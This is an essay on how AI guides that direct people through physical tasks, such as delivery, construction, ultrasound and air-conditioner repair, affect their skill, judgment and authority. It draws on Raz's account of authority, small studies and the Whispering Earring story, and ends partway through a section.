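# How an AI should guide a person step by step without eroding their judgment

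## What it means for an AI to guide someone step by step

Step-by-step guidance means telling a person what to do next as they carry out a task, and adjusting to what they do. Satellite navigation is the most familiar example. The driver enters an address, the device announces the turns one at a time, and it calculates a new route if the driver misses one. Warehouse headsets that read out one shelf location after another work the same way. The guide is the system that gives the instructions, whether a language model, an app or an older device.

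For a long time each guide covered a single kind of task, because engineers had to build the map or the procedure in advance. An AI model with a camera feed can suggest a next step in a much wider range of situations, including ones nobody prepared it for, such as a fuse box or a half-assembled wardrobe. Someone therefore has to decide how much such a guide explains, how easily the person can refuse a suggestion, and when it should stay quiet and let them work the problem out.

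### The guidance loop

An AI guide repeats five operations. It observes through a camera, a microphone, a position sensor or the person's own reports. It estimates which step the person has reached, chooses the next instruction, and delivers it as speech, text or an arrow displayed on smart glasses. Then it checks the result and uses what it finds as the first observation of the next round.

Mistakes can enter anywhere in the loop. Glare can obscure a label. The guide can think a loose screw has been removed, then give a correct instruction for a step the person hasn't reached. It can choose a procedure for a different model of the machine, or say "the left one" to someone facing the other way. If it skips the check, it builds later steps on an earlier error. These mistakes all sound the same to the person wearing the headset, because the guide delivers each instruction calmly and fluently.

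An AI guide's sensors miss some of what matters in manual work. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists who do hands-on laboratory and field work and made little use of AI there. They explained that the consequences of an error could be too serious, that a chatbot is awkward to consult in a clean room or a forest, and that AI lacked their tacit knowledge, the practical kind that people struggle to put into words. In one example, a nuclear physicist knows by feel how to handle a delicate fuel capsule, which no video would capture. Twelve interviews, mostly with people who had chatbots in mind, are better evidence of attitudes than of what a camera-equipped guide could do. But even a better model would lack information about touch unless somebody added a sensor for it.

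Guidance falls between two more familiar uses of AI. When a person asks an AI a question, the person makes the plan and chooses when to ask and what to do with the answer. When an AI agent acts for someone, by booking a flight or rewriting a file, the agent makes the plan and carries it out, and the person looks at the result. When an AI guides someone, the AI makes the plan and the person carries it out. The person is then the last check before anything happens in the physical world, and often the one who gets hurt if it goes wrong, but they know less about the plan than if they had made it themselves.

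### Skill, judgment and authority

Guidance can change a person's skill, judgment and authority, and arguments about guidance go wrong when people confuse the three. Skill is the ability to carry out a task without the guide. Judgment is the ability to tell whether an instruction fits the situation and one's own aims, and to act on the answer. Authority is the right to decide, which includes setting the goal, refusing a step and stopping. Skill and judgment belong to the person and change slowly. Authority comes from ownership, law or a contract, and it can change quickly, for example when a manager withdraws it.

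A cook with twenty years of restaurant experience joins a chain that displays every step on a screen and forbids cooks to depart from it. One evening the instruction is to take the chicken off the grill, but she can see that it is still pink. She knows the instruction is wrong and how to cook the chicken properly, but she would get a written warning for leaving it on another two minutes. She still has her skill and judgment, but no longer has the authority to act on them.

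Suppose her nephew, who has only ever cooked from the screen, buys his own restaurant and installs the same system. He has full authority, but he lacks the skill to run a dinner service with the screen off. Yet he too can see that the chicken is pink. Judging a particular step often takes much less knowledge than doing the whole job, which is one reason to hope that a novice can still catch some of the guide's errors.

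The distinction also shows why no single remedy works in every case. Training would help the nephew but not his aunt. A "refuse" button gives a person the authority to refuse, at least formally, but doesn't help them judge when to use it.

### An account from the receiving end

In *Teleoperated Humans*, the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman (2026) gives a plain account of following an AI's instructions. Kaufman had written an app that turns whistling into synthesizer sounds and wanted it in Apple's Mac App Store, which has complicated rules and picky reviewers. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to walk him through the process. The agent worked out what needed doing, changed the app to fit Apple's restrictions, built it, and gave him the tasks it could not do. He recorded a demonstration video, which required whistling, and registered as a developer, which was a legal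 act. He also tidied up the app's description.

For the rest, Kaufman mostly followed instructions on where to click. One instruction was to choose a particular option on a form and avoid a similar-looking one, with a brief explanation of what the other option was for. So even this minimal guidance included some explanation at the point where a beginner would most likely make a mistake. Apple accepted the app in the first round without comments, and Kaufman is sure he could not have managed that alone on a first attempt.

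He called the experience being "teleoperated", a word engineers normally use for controlling a robot from a distance, and found it "relatively mindless". He made no effort to learn the procedure, much as a visitor doesn't memorise the streets of a city they won't return to. He gave it just enough attention to make sure he "wasn't doing anything dumb", and he expects people to stop doing even that with more capable systems. In the terms above, he gained no skill, kept his authority throughout (it was his app, and his idea to submit it), and used little judgment. This is one man's report about a task done almost entirely on a computer, and he was already a programmer. The same light attention would have been less useful to someone who could not have recognised "anything dumb".

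Kaufman compares this kind of guidance to driving by GPS, where the device handles the strategy and the driver handles the pedals and the traffic. He notes that no guide could talk a non-driver through a city, because driving happens in real time and mistakes kill people. Navigation apps work because so many people can already drive. He therefore expects the next jobs to be ones where the movements are fairly simple, timing is not critical, and employers pay well for knowledge and judgment. His candidates include electricians, mechanics, healthcare technicians and inspectors. He expects work without regulatory barriers to change first, so heating and air-conditioning technicians, whom he describes as typically unlicensed, would come before electricians, and surgeons well after both. A guide could change a trade without covering all of it. If novices with glasses could do 90% of the work,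 some of the former professionals could spend their time on the remaining 10%.

In support, he observes that electricians already learn with an expert looking over their shoulder. But an apprentice becomes an electrician, and the supervising journeyman is trying to bring that about. Nothing in the App Store episode was meant to teach Kaufman to submit the next app alone, and he didn't want it to.

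Kaufman thinks the change is mostly not a good thing. He argues that if AI can direct human hands, advances in AI will lead to further advances sooner. Society will then have less time to prepare, companies will rush immature systems into use, and the chance of a catastrophe will rise, including the chance of AI killing everyone. This concern has little to do with the worker, and on the mindlessness of the jobs he says only "for better or worse". Making the guide considerate would not address his main worry. A guide that taught well and took refusals gracefully might spread faster, because people would like it more.

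*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes the same arrangement as the first stage of a possible period of growth in physical production. The paper is a rough research note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its three stages are AI-directed human labour, fully automated robot factories and nanotechnology. In the first, workers wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and AI systems monitor what they do, advise each of them in real time and coordinate large projects. People do physical work in this scenario because their thinking no longer adds anything useful. This stage comes before the factories because it needs only better AI, whereas the factories also need better robots.

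Davidson and Hadshar guess that the stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive individual workers, a tripling from better-run organisations, and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs. Step-by-step guidance would directly deliver only the doubling from individual productivity. That estimate rests partly on studies in which the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and on the assumption that good advice can close that gap. It does not come from measurements of guided workers. In separate footnotes, they grant that higher productivity "might come at the cost of freedom" and that AI direction could make workers easier to swap for one another and so flatten wages.

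### What is in use in late 2026

Practice is well behind these forecasts, and some of the products exist mainly as announcements. The best-documented product is a pair of glasses for delivery drivers, which Amazon presented in October 2025 as a way to work without looking down at a phone. Once the driver has parked, the display points out the right package in the van and gives turn-by-turn walking directions to the door. The driver can also use the glasses to photograph the delivered parcel. Amazon listed a warning for parcels left at the wrong door only among the features it expected in future versions. The glasses as announced could therefore perform the parts of the loop that choose and deliver an instruction, but could not yet check for the most obvious mistake.

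More than 500 drivers wore the glasses in an 18-month pilot and completed over 275,000 deliveries, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon drivers are getting AI glasses*. Each driver averaged around 550 deliveries, or one a day, so most of them almost certainly did not use the glasses for every stop on every shift. Garland (2026), in *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers*, reported on November 9 that Amazon planned to deploy 5,000 pairs during the year and more in 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out*, cites a Bloomberg column in which Dave Lee gives the goal as more than 20,000 drivers by the end of 2027. Amazon says that wearing the glasses is voluntary, but Lee points out that drivers work under heavy pressure to finish their routes, which may make a voluntary aid hard to turn down if it saves time.

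Construction guidance is at an earlier stage. NavigateAI, a start-up that recently came out of secrecy with $25 million from investors, offers building workers an assistant that instructs them and checks quality through a phone or camera glasses. Hawking (2026), in *Guess What the Tech Industry's Solution to Construction Labor Shortages*, gives no number of users and is scornful of the idea. Hawking worked in construction on and off for most of ten years, and he imagines talking a beginner through laying one brick. The beginner forgets to tap the trowel, so the mortar drops off as the brick turns over. The brick sits crooked, and by then the rest of the crew has finished the row. Hawking is arguing from experience and tested no product, but the weakness he describes is real. In some trades the error is over before any instruction could arrive, and only practice prevents it. Equipment makers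 are nonetheless preparing for the market. In June, Viture and Nvidia unveiled Helix, a pair of safety glasses meant for "assisted workflows" on the job (Diaz, 2026, *Useful AI*).

### A capacitor in a home air conditioner

Replacing the capacitor in a home air conditioner shows most of the difficulties of guiding someone step by step, and the job belongs to the trade that Kaufman expects to change first. The capacitor is a metal can in the outdoor unit that stores electric charge and helps the motors start and run. Capacitors wear out, and a technician can replace one quickly. But the part can hold a dangerous charge after the power is off, so whoever replaces it has to discharge it safely before touching the terminals.

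A novice tries this at her own house, wearing camera glasses connected to an AI guide. The guide has her cut the power, open the panel, confirm with a meter that the supply is dead, and discharge the capacitor with a discharge tool. It then reads the old capacitor's label to find out which replacement she needs. The capacitor is rated at 45 microfarads, a measure of how much charge it stores at a given voltage. The guide misreads this as 35 because of grime and glare, and tells her to fit the 35-microfarad capacitor from her box of spares.

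The wrong part may well seem to work. The motor could start, run hotter than it should and fail early, so a check that consists of feeling for cold air would pass. Her one good chance to catch the mistake is to compare the number on the old can with the number on the new one, which takes no knowledge of electricity. If she fits the part anyway, that is over-reliance, which means following a wrong instruction that the person could have recognised as wrong. If she stops and questions it, that is a warranted refusal. The instruction to discharge the capacitor poses the opposite problem, because it is correct but she can't see the reason for it. A novice who skips it because the power is already off could be badly hurt, so a guide that simply encouraged her to doubt it more would be no improvement. Her position would change again if she were a trainee in her first week at a repair company that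 issued the glasses and timed each visit, because questioning the 35 would make the visit longer.

There are four competing views of how an AI guide should treat the person it is guiding. The first is that it should give the right next step and little else, because talk slows the work and the way to prevent misread labels is to read them better. The second is that the person should remain the one who decides, so the guide should show what it bases an instruction on and make it easy to say no. The third is that the guide should teach the person and then withdraw, so that they can manage the next repair without it. The fourth is that the employer's quotas and penalties, and the worker's right to stop work, matter more than how the guide behaves. Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on questions that evidence can address: whether following directions weakens skill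 and judgment, whether reasons help people notice a wrong instruction, and whether people refuse when they should.

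## The view that the guide should give the right next step and little else

The woman replacing her capacitor wants a cool house by evening. She chose that goal herself, she may not open the unit again for ten years, and capacitors don't interest her. On this view, a guide that respects her gives her the correct next step at the right moment and otherwise leaves her alone. An unrequested explanation takes up her attention while her hands are inside a machine, and an unrequested lesson is arguably worse, because it replaces her goal of a working air conditioner with somebody else's goal of making her a more capable homeowner. Kaufman got his app into the store without learning Apple's procedure, and it is hard to see what he would have gained from being made to learn it.

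In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher defends much of this view, with conditions. He starts from the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's 1911 remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. Thought is in short supply, so people should save it for the moments that matter. The usual objection is that people get worse at whatever they hand over. Danaher grants that this is plausible but doesn't think it settles the matter, and he gives his own budgeting as an example. He was bad at it and found it mind-numbing. Then his bank began sorting his spending automatically and suggesting savings. He has probably lost some ability, since he no longer tries to keep track in his head, but he saves more money every month.

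Danaher's rule is to avoid an assistant when the task is worth doing for its own sake, the loss of ability would spread widely through one's life, and the practical benefit is slight. A capacitor swap at home meets none of these conditions. He adds that people who are short of money or time tend to have less attention left, so they may gain the most from handing over some of the thinking. But he limits his argument to personal use, so it doesn't cover the trainee at the repair company, who may replace several capacitors a week and whose wages may come to depend on knowing how.

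### Raz's test for following directions

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the "normal justification thesis" to explain when it makes sense to let someone else's directives decide what one does. One party normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following that party's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The reasons must be the follower's own. Here, the homeowner wants cold air, no electric shock and a small bill. A competent guide easily meets Raz's condition, because she has never seen a capacitor before and is likely to do better on those counts by following the guide than by working the job out herself.

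Raz also claimed that a directive replaces the reasons behind it. Himma quotes him in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* as writing that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others". Raz compares the authority to an arbitrator, who has already weighed what both sides have to say. A party who weighs the ruling against those same considerations counts them twice. There is also a practical argument for deferring. Suppose the guide is right about 99 steps in 100, and the homeowner on her own would be right about 70. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she is back to 70. She benefits from the guide's better record only if she follows it when they disagree.

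That seems to commit her to fitting the 35-microfarad capacitor. Raz addressed this difficulty by distinguishing large mistakes from clear ones. Someone adding up thirty numbers can be wrong by several thousand without anybody noticing unless they redo the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, even if the error is small. A 35 next to a 45 is also a clear mistake. Raz took no position on whether a clear mistake cancels a directive. He pointed out only that such an exception would be consistent with his account, because people can spot a clear mistake without going back over all the reasons.

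Directives also have a limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager whose instruction displaces an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but may not displace the fact that the work is dangerous or immoral. Likewise, the guide's order of steps can replace the homeowner's hunches about the order, but it doesn't settle what she should do if she smells burning. Raz later added, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. This is true of choosing a capacitor but probably not of choosing a spouse.

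Several philosophers deny that any of this amounts to authority. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall, 2011) argues that the benefit of obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't give that person a right to be obeyed. Himma makes much the same objection in the title of his critique. AI raises a further doubt, because a system that arguably can't bear moral responsibility may not be able to impose obligations on anyone. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves that question open, but compares such a system to a child who orders about her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey her.

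Someone who wants a terse guide can concede all of this. Their view requires only that following the guide is sensible, not that the homeowner owes it obedience, and she keeps the right to refuse a step or stop. Danaher, who uses Raz's separate account of personal autonomy, makes the related point that unquestioningly following a single recommendation one doesn't understand may make the choice less rational, but a person can still understand perfectly well why she decided to defer.

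### What people have done with directions they did not understand

The clearest cases come from medicine. An automated external defibrillator speaks its instructions aloud, analyses the heart's rhythm and allows a shock only if the rhythm calls for one. In 1999 Gundry, Comess and colleagues published a comparison of 15 untrained schoolchildren, aged eleven and twelve, with 22 emergency medical technicians and paramedics, all using such a device in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver the shock and the professionals took 67. Every child placed the pads acceptably and kept clear of the mannequin during the shock. The sample was small and a real collapse is more frightening than a mannequin, but the children completed a task they could not have explained.

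Explanation did help in a later and much larger test. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, put 236 medical students through a mock cardiac arrest in their first week of study, before and after a short course of general instruction. The students did better after the course. This result is compatible with the first view, which is a complaint about the timing of explanation, because a few minutes of theory in a classroom don't delay a dying patient's treatment.

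Heart ultrasound is a harder test, because the operator has to find standard views of a moving organ between the ribs, and sonographers normally train for years. Narang and colleagues (2021) gave eight nurses with no ultrasound experience a system that told them step by step how to move the probe. Each nurse scanned 30 patients. Cardiovascular Business reported that 98.8% of the scans were good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and to look for fluid around the heart. For right ventricle size, the figure was 92.5%. The results were much weaker for the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. *AI Guidance Helps Novices Perform Echocardiography* reports that the nurses' scans of this vein were good enough in 57.4% of cases, compared with 91.5% for experienced sonographers.

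A competing product has since done better. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with eight nurses and 240 patients in New York and Bordeaux. The nurses had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. The software drew an oval for the probe's current position over an arrow for where it should be, and the nurse moved the probe until the two matched. It gave no reasons. All 240 of the nurses' exams were good enough for the four main assessments, as were all of the experts'. Results were again weaker for the vena cava, where 78.3% of the nurses' exams were good enough, compared with 98.3% of the experts'.

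The software recorded a clip automatically once the image was good enough, and 99.7% of those clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% when the nurses decided when to record. This gap is weak evidence for letting the software decide, because the nurses probably recorded manually when it couldn't find a good view, so the manual clips would have come from harder scans. A cardiologist still has to interpret the images. The trial by Trost and colleagues had no group of novices working without guidance, and the company that makes the software paid for it.

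Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, supplied the missing comparison and found that practising with guidance left residents better at scanning, a benefit that designers of a terse guide would not have counted on. They randomly assigned 38 hospital residents to use a portable scanner on the wards for two weeks, with or without on-screen guidance. Then they tested everyone on a different make of scanner to see whether the skill carried over. Of the 33 who came back, those who had used the guidance took a median of 151 seconds to collect five views, and the others took 267. The guided group's images also scored higher, 15 against 11 on a scale that runs to 25. The unguided group was no faster than it had been at the start.

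After about five uses each, the residents seem to have kept some skill from a guide that only pointed. The evidence is limited because everyone scanned the same healthy volunteer, the residents knew which device they had been given, and two weeks is too short to show whether they would come to depend on the arrows. As doctors, they also knew what a heart should look like on a screen.

### The 2025 study of physical tasks

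The study closest to the camera glasses in the air-conditioner example is a small one of people working with an AI guide on an augmented-reality headset. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students to make tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and to apply a tourniquet. Each student did each task three times, once with only its name and a brief description of the goal, once with written step-by-step instructions, and once with the AI guide, for a total of 144 sessions. The order of the three conditions varied from student to student.

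| First attempt | Success | Step errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 20% | 38.75% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 28.57% | 18.37% | 144 seconds |
| AI guide | 70% | 16.43% | 187 seconds |

The gap between the AI guide and no help overstates the guide's benefit, because someone who hears only "dessert quesadilla" doesn't know which recipe the researchers have in mind. Paper instructions are a fairer comparison, since they also gave students the steps. Compared with paper, the guide more than doubled the success rate but barely changed the share of steps that went wrong. Perhaps it mainly prevented the errors that ruin the whole task, since unlike paper it could detect when someone did a step out of order or took too long, and start a conversation about it. The difference may also be partly luck, because 12 people and four tasks allow only 48 first attempts across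 all three conditions. The guide was also the slowest option, and the students rated the relevance of its answers at 2.67 out of 5.

The later runs tested whether students had learned anything from the first. Students who had started with the AI guide and then worked unassisted succeeded 66.67% of the time and made errors in 18.45% of steps, compared with 50% and 20.09% for those who had started with paper. Students who used paper after the AI guide succeeded 75% of the time and made errors in only 6.7% of steps, compared with 60% and 25% for those who used paper after starting with no help. Bellos and colleagues conclude that the guide is an effective training tool, but these results are weak support for that. People improve at making a quesadilla the second time anyway, and no student did the same task unassisted twice, so the study didn't measure the effect of repetition alone. The results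 do count against the idea that a person learns nothing from being told what to do.

### When a check pays

A terse guide still has to decide when to interrupt the work for a check, and simple arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that an instruction is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the time lost if the error gets through, and *c* the time the check takes. Without the check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the person always spends *c* and still loses *L* on the errors that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is therefore worth making when

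*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one instruction in a hundred is wrong and a five-second check catches half the errors. The check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 3,600 = 18 seconds if a mistake would waste an hour, but only 1.5 seconds if it would waste five minutes. The check is worth making only if a mistake would waste more than 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. A guide that made someone check every step of assembling a bookshelf would waste more time than it saved.

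The formula leaves out false alarms. If the check also leads the person to reject 5% of correct instructions, and each wrong rejection takes five minutes to sort out, that adds almost 15 seconds to each check on average, for a total of about 20 seconds. The check is then no longer worth making, even when a mistake would waste an hour. Easy, unambiguous checks are therefore worth much more than general encouragement to be suspicious.

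Warehouses already use a check of this kind. In voice picking, a worker hears each shelf location and quantity through a headset and confirms aloud. The head of one supplier told Logistics Management that the technology helps "take the thinking out" of the job. To confirm the location, the worker reads out a short random code posted at the shelf, which takes a moment and should catch nearly every wrong turn. But a manager at another supplier says pickers memorise the codes "surprisingly quickly". A picker who recites the code from memory can pass the check while standing at the wrong shelf, so *d* falls towards zero while the check takes as long as before.

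### The air conditioner in few words

The guide would start with "Switch off the breaker marked AC" and say nothing more until the camera showed the switch in the off position. It would then have her remove the panel and put the meter's probes on two terminals, and would continue only once the display showed that the supply was dead. The guide would not need to explain the reason for any of these steps.

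At the capacitor it would say a little more: "Don't touch the metal. It can shock you even with the power off. Put the tool across these two points first." The reason is worth the three seconds it takes to say, because she might well skip the step without it.

The guide has misread the label on the old capacitor as 35, but it doesn't tell her that. It asks her to wipe the label and read out the number before the letters µF. She reads 45, and it tells her to fit a new one with the same number. If she had heard "35" first, she might have seen a 35. Suppose fitting the wrong part would waste two hours, and reading the label takes five seconds and catches nine errors in ten. The check then saves time on average if the guide misreads more than about one label in 1,300. She still doesn't know what a microfarad is, and the guide explains it, in one sentence, only if she asks. Otherwise it moves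 on to the next wire.

### A guide that is wrong, or works for someone else

The main objection is that this view assumes a guide that is reliable and on her side. Following the guide fails Raz's test if it does worse than she would on her own or serves somebody else's reasons, even if the job goes smoothly. Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority passes the test, and Placani criticises his account over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is hard for a novice to meet, because the less she knows about air conditioners, the more she stands to gain from a guide and the less able she is to tell whether it is good or just fluent.

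Even a guide used at home may serve its maker's interests over the user's. A company that sells parts could build a guide that recommends a new fan motor along with the capacitor, in the same tone. Danaher advises people to avoid an assistant if they find its maker's motives abhorrent and don't face an overwhelming number of options. He also thinks people have more power to refuse than critics suggest, and that when a few well-known companies control the technology, it is at least easier to find someone to hold responsible. These points are less reassuring for the trainee, who chose neither the guide nor the goal.

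Defenders of the terse guide reply that these are objections to bad guides, and that more explanation wouldn't make a bad guide good. A system that misreads the label will explain fluently why 35 is correct, and one built to sell motors will argue persuasively for buying a motor. Defenders would prefer published error rates for each kind of task, disclosure of who pays for the advice, and a few checks that don't depend on the guide's own perception. A nurse who has seen such figures from the ultrasound trials, for example, can rely on the guide for the left ventricle and call a sonographer for the vena cava.

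I think the reply works against the demand for constant explanation, but it leaves two problems.

The arithmetic treats *d* as fixed, but Kaufman expects people to stop paying even loose attention as guides improve. The pickers who memorised their codes had already stopped looking at the shelf. If following directions also erodes skill, as some evidence suggests, *d* will fall further. Scott Alexander's story of the Whispering Earring, whose advice is always good, suggests that even a guide that met both conditions perfectly would not satisfy everyone.

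The other problem is estimating *p*, the chance of a wrong instruction. Trost and colleagues could measure how well their guide worked because it did one job with one kind of probe, and five cardiologists graded the results. A guide for any household repair would have to deal with fuse boxes and air conditioners that nobody had tested it on. To justify putting *p* at 1%, its maker would need comparable figures for many tasks, such as reading dirty labels in bad light.

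## The view that the person should remain the one who decides

On this view, the homeowner should run the repair, with the guide as her adviser. She knows things that the camera on her glasses won't pick up. She can feel that a screw is about to strip, and she remembers that the previous owner did his own wiring. If the guide is wrong, she gets the shock and pays for the new motor. She may also want something slightly different from what the guide assumes, such as keeping the old unit running for six weeks until the house is sold.

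The right to refuse a step, which defenders of the terse guide also support, is of little use to a person who can't tell which step to refuse. To keep the person in charge, a guide has to give them enough information to judge the steps that matter, and accept their decision if they refuse one.

### Why a guide that is usually right still needs her

Suppose the labels in her breaker box have faded, and the guide tells her to switch off the main supply to the house. This is sound electrical advice for working on the air conditioner, but the guide has no information about her father, who is asleep upstairs with an oxygen machine that runs off the mains. A better guide might ask whether anyone in the house depends on electricity, but no guide can ask about everything, and she already knew the answer.

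Raz's argument for deferring is a good reason not to overrule a guide on a hunch, but a much weaker reason to carry on after noticing something specific. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 instructions are wrong, and that she notices a clear mismatch, such as different numbers on the old and new capacitors, with 60 of the wrong instructions and 50 of the right ones. When she sees a mismatch, the chance that the instruction is wrong is 60 in 110, or about 55%. If she instead has only a vague unease, which she feels with the same 60 wrong instructions but also with 1,980 of the right ones, the chance is 60 in 2,040, or about 3%.

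A person can follow an excellent guide nearly all the time and still be right to stop when the numbers don't match. A guide can also improve their judgment by telling them what a mismatch would look like.

On some questions, the guide has no better answer than the person does. Someone with a broken air conditioner, for example, could discharge a capacitor for the first time, or pay a technician and spend another night in the heat. The guide can estimate the danger and the price, but how much risk she takes is up to her.

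### The Whispering Earring

Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), a very short story better known as "The Whispering Earring", makes a case against following even a perfect adviser. A topaz earring whispers advice to its wearer. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. From then on, its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it aims only at the wearer's own happiness. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following the advice, and none was glad to have disobeyed it.

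At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests what to have for breakfast. Finally it switches to hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, and the wearer learns to obey them by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have grown. A sage investigating the earring talks to it for two hours, takes it off, and advises the city to lock it in its deepest vault. Kaufman links to the story when he predicts that AI-directed workers will stop needing to think for themselves.

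The story's argument has five steps:

1. At every decision, the earring's advice is better for the wearer than the wearer's own choice would have been.
2. So at every decision, taken by itself, the wearer does better by following the advice.
3. Someone who follows it at every decision stops using their own judgment, which withers.
4. The successful life that results is no longer one that the wearer is leading.
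5. Losing that is bad enough to outweigh the success.

If all five hold, a person can be wrong to always follow an adviser, even though each piece of advice is right. The person can't discover this by asking at each step whether the advice is good.

*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, denies the fourth and fifth steps. It argues that if the wearer's neocortex has gone but they still love the same family and like the same breakfast, their memories and character must be stored somewhere, and the earring is the only place left. Perhaps the wearer has moved to better hardware. The essay draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. Against the fifth step, its author compares the earring to the stimulants he takes for ADHD. They make it easier for him to do what he already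 wanted to do, and he doesn't miss the struggle.

One commenter answered that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, he would win more games but play less chess. The author replied that Stockfish is fine for anyone who only wants to win. Another commenter pointed out that the earring replaces the wearer's decisions with more effective ones, whereas a copy of the wearer's mind would reproduce them, so it is hard to see why the result should count as the same person. The chess example is persuasive because people play chess for the sake of playing, but few people work with capacitors for its own sake.

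Other readers deny the third step. Dentosal's *Sadly the whispering earring* (2026) applies the story to relying on Claude. One commenter there doubted that the earring would take over more than its wearer wanted, since a good earring would surely help someone who valued their independence to keep it. Another observed that rich people already have coaches, managers and assistants who do much the same job. These are fair points about the story, but we need evidence to know whether real guides weaken people's judgment, and a maker who profits from heavy use has little reason to build a guide that teaches independence.

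An early reader of Alexander's blog proposed a rule for wearing the earring despite the danger. They would wear it for a day or two each week, and take it off for a month if it ever gave an instruction for which they could see no plausible rationale. A person would lose very little by following this rule with an honest guide that gave its reasons.

None of these replies defends the first step for any existing system. *Contra the usual interpretation* concedes that current models are not perfectly aligned, competent or honest. One critic used the essay itself as an example. The author had disclosed using Claude to help structure it, and the critic thought the AI had padded it and missed an obvious counterargument. The critic suggested that a better parable would feature an earring that makes worse decisions than its wearer but spares them the thinking. The author rejected the charge.

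The homeowner therefore has two reasons to keep using her judgment. The first is that real guides make mistakes that she may be the only one able to catch, though this reason will weaken as guides improve. The second, which comes from the story, would remain even if guides were perfect. It hardly applies to someone who fixes an air conditioner once in ten years, but it matters much more for someone who wears the glasses throughout her life, to cook, drive, work and argue with her sister.

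### What AI developers' rules ask for

The rules that several AI companies publish for their models' behaviour partly support this view. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its GPT models to act, around five values. One is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. GPT may point out a consequence the person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

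The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, describes a new example in the Model Spec, in which a user who once asked GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Under the Spec, GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, rather than order at once or refuse outright. If a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to learn, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off, without giving an unwanted lecture, and offer either to do the task or to work on it together. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a related rule that GPT should state its assumption or ask when a situation is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one whose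 bank details have changed.

By the same logic, a guide that is unsure about a grimy label should say so. But the people in these examples can stop and think, as with the cake, whereas someone holding a meter probe in each hand can't consider a trade-off. The previous Spec, from August, told models to be concise and conversational when speaking aloud. OpenAI dropped that along with most of its guidance on style, which it now leaves largely to users' preferences, but a first-time user has not yet formed a preference about how much a voice should say while she works. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

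It is also unclear how well the rules would protect the trainee at the repair company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of them are defaults that developers and users can change. A company that built its own guide on GPT could presumably make it explain less to shorten visits. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

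Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character than on rules of action, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. In the version published in January 2026, the test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to a person who has said they want to improve. This test gives sensible answers for both the homeowner and the trainee, if the guide knows which one it is talking to. A guide that sees only a pair of hands and an open panel would have to ask before the work starts.

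Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and it requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A guide following this priority would leave the house hot if the person didn't want to go on. But control over a model means something different when the model acts through a person's hands, because she can silence the guide at any moment, but that won't restore a wire she has already cut on its advice. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

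### How a guide can leave the decisions to her

A guide still has to apply these general principles in what it says and does during a repair. Six kinds of conduct would cover most of what this requires.

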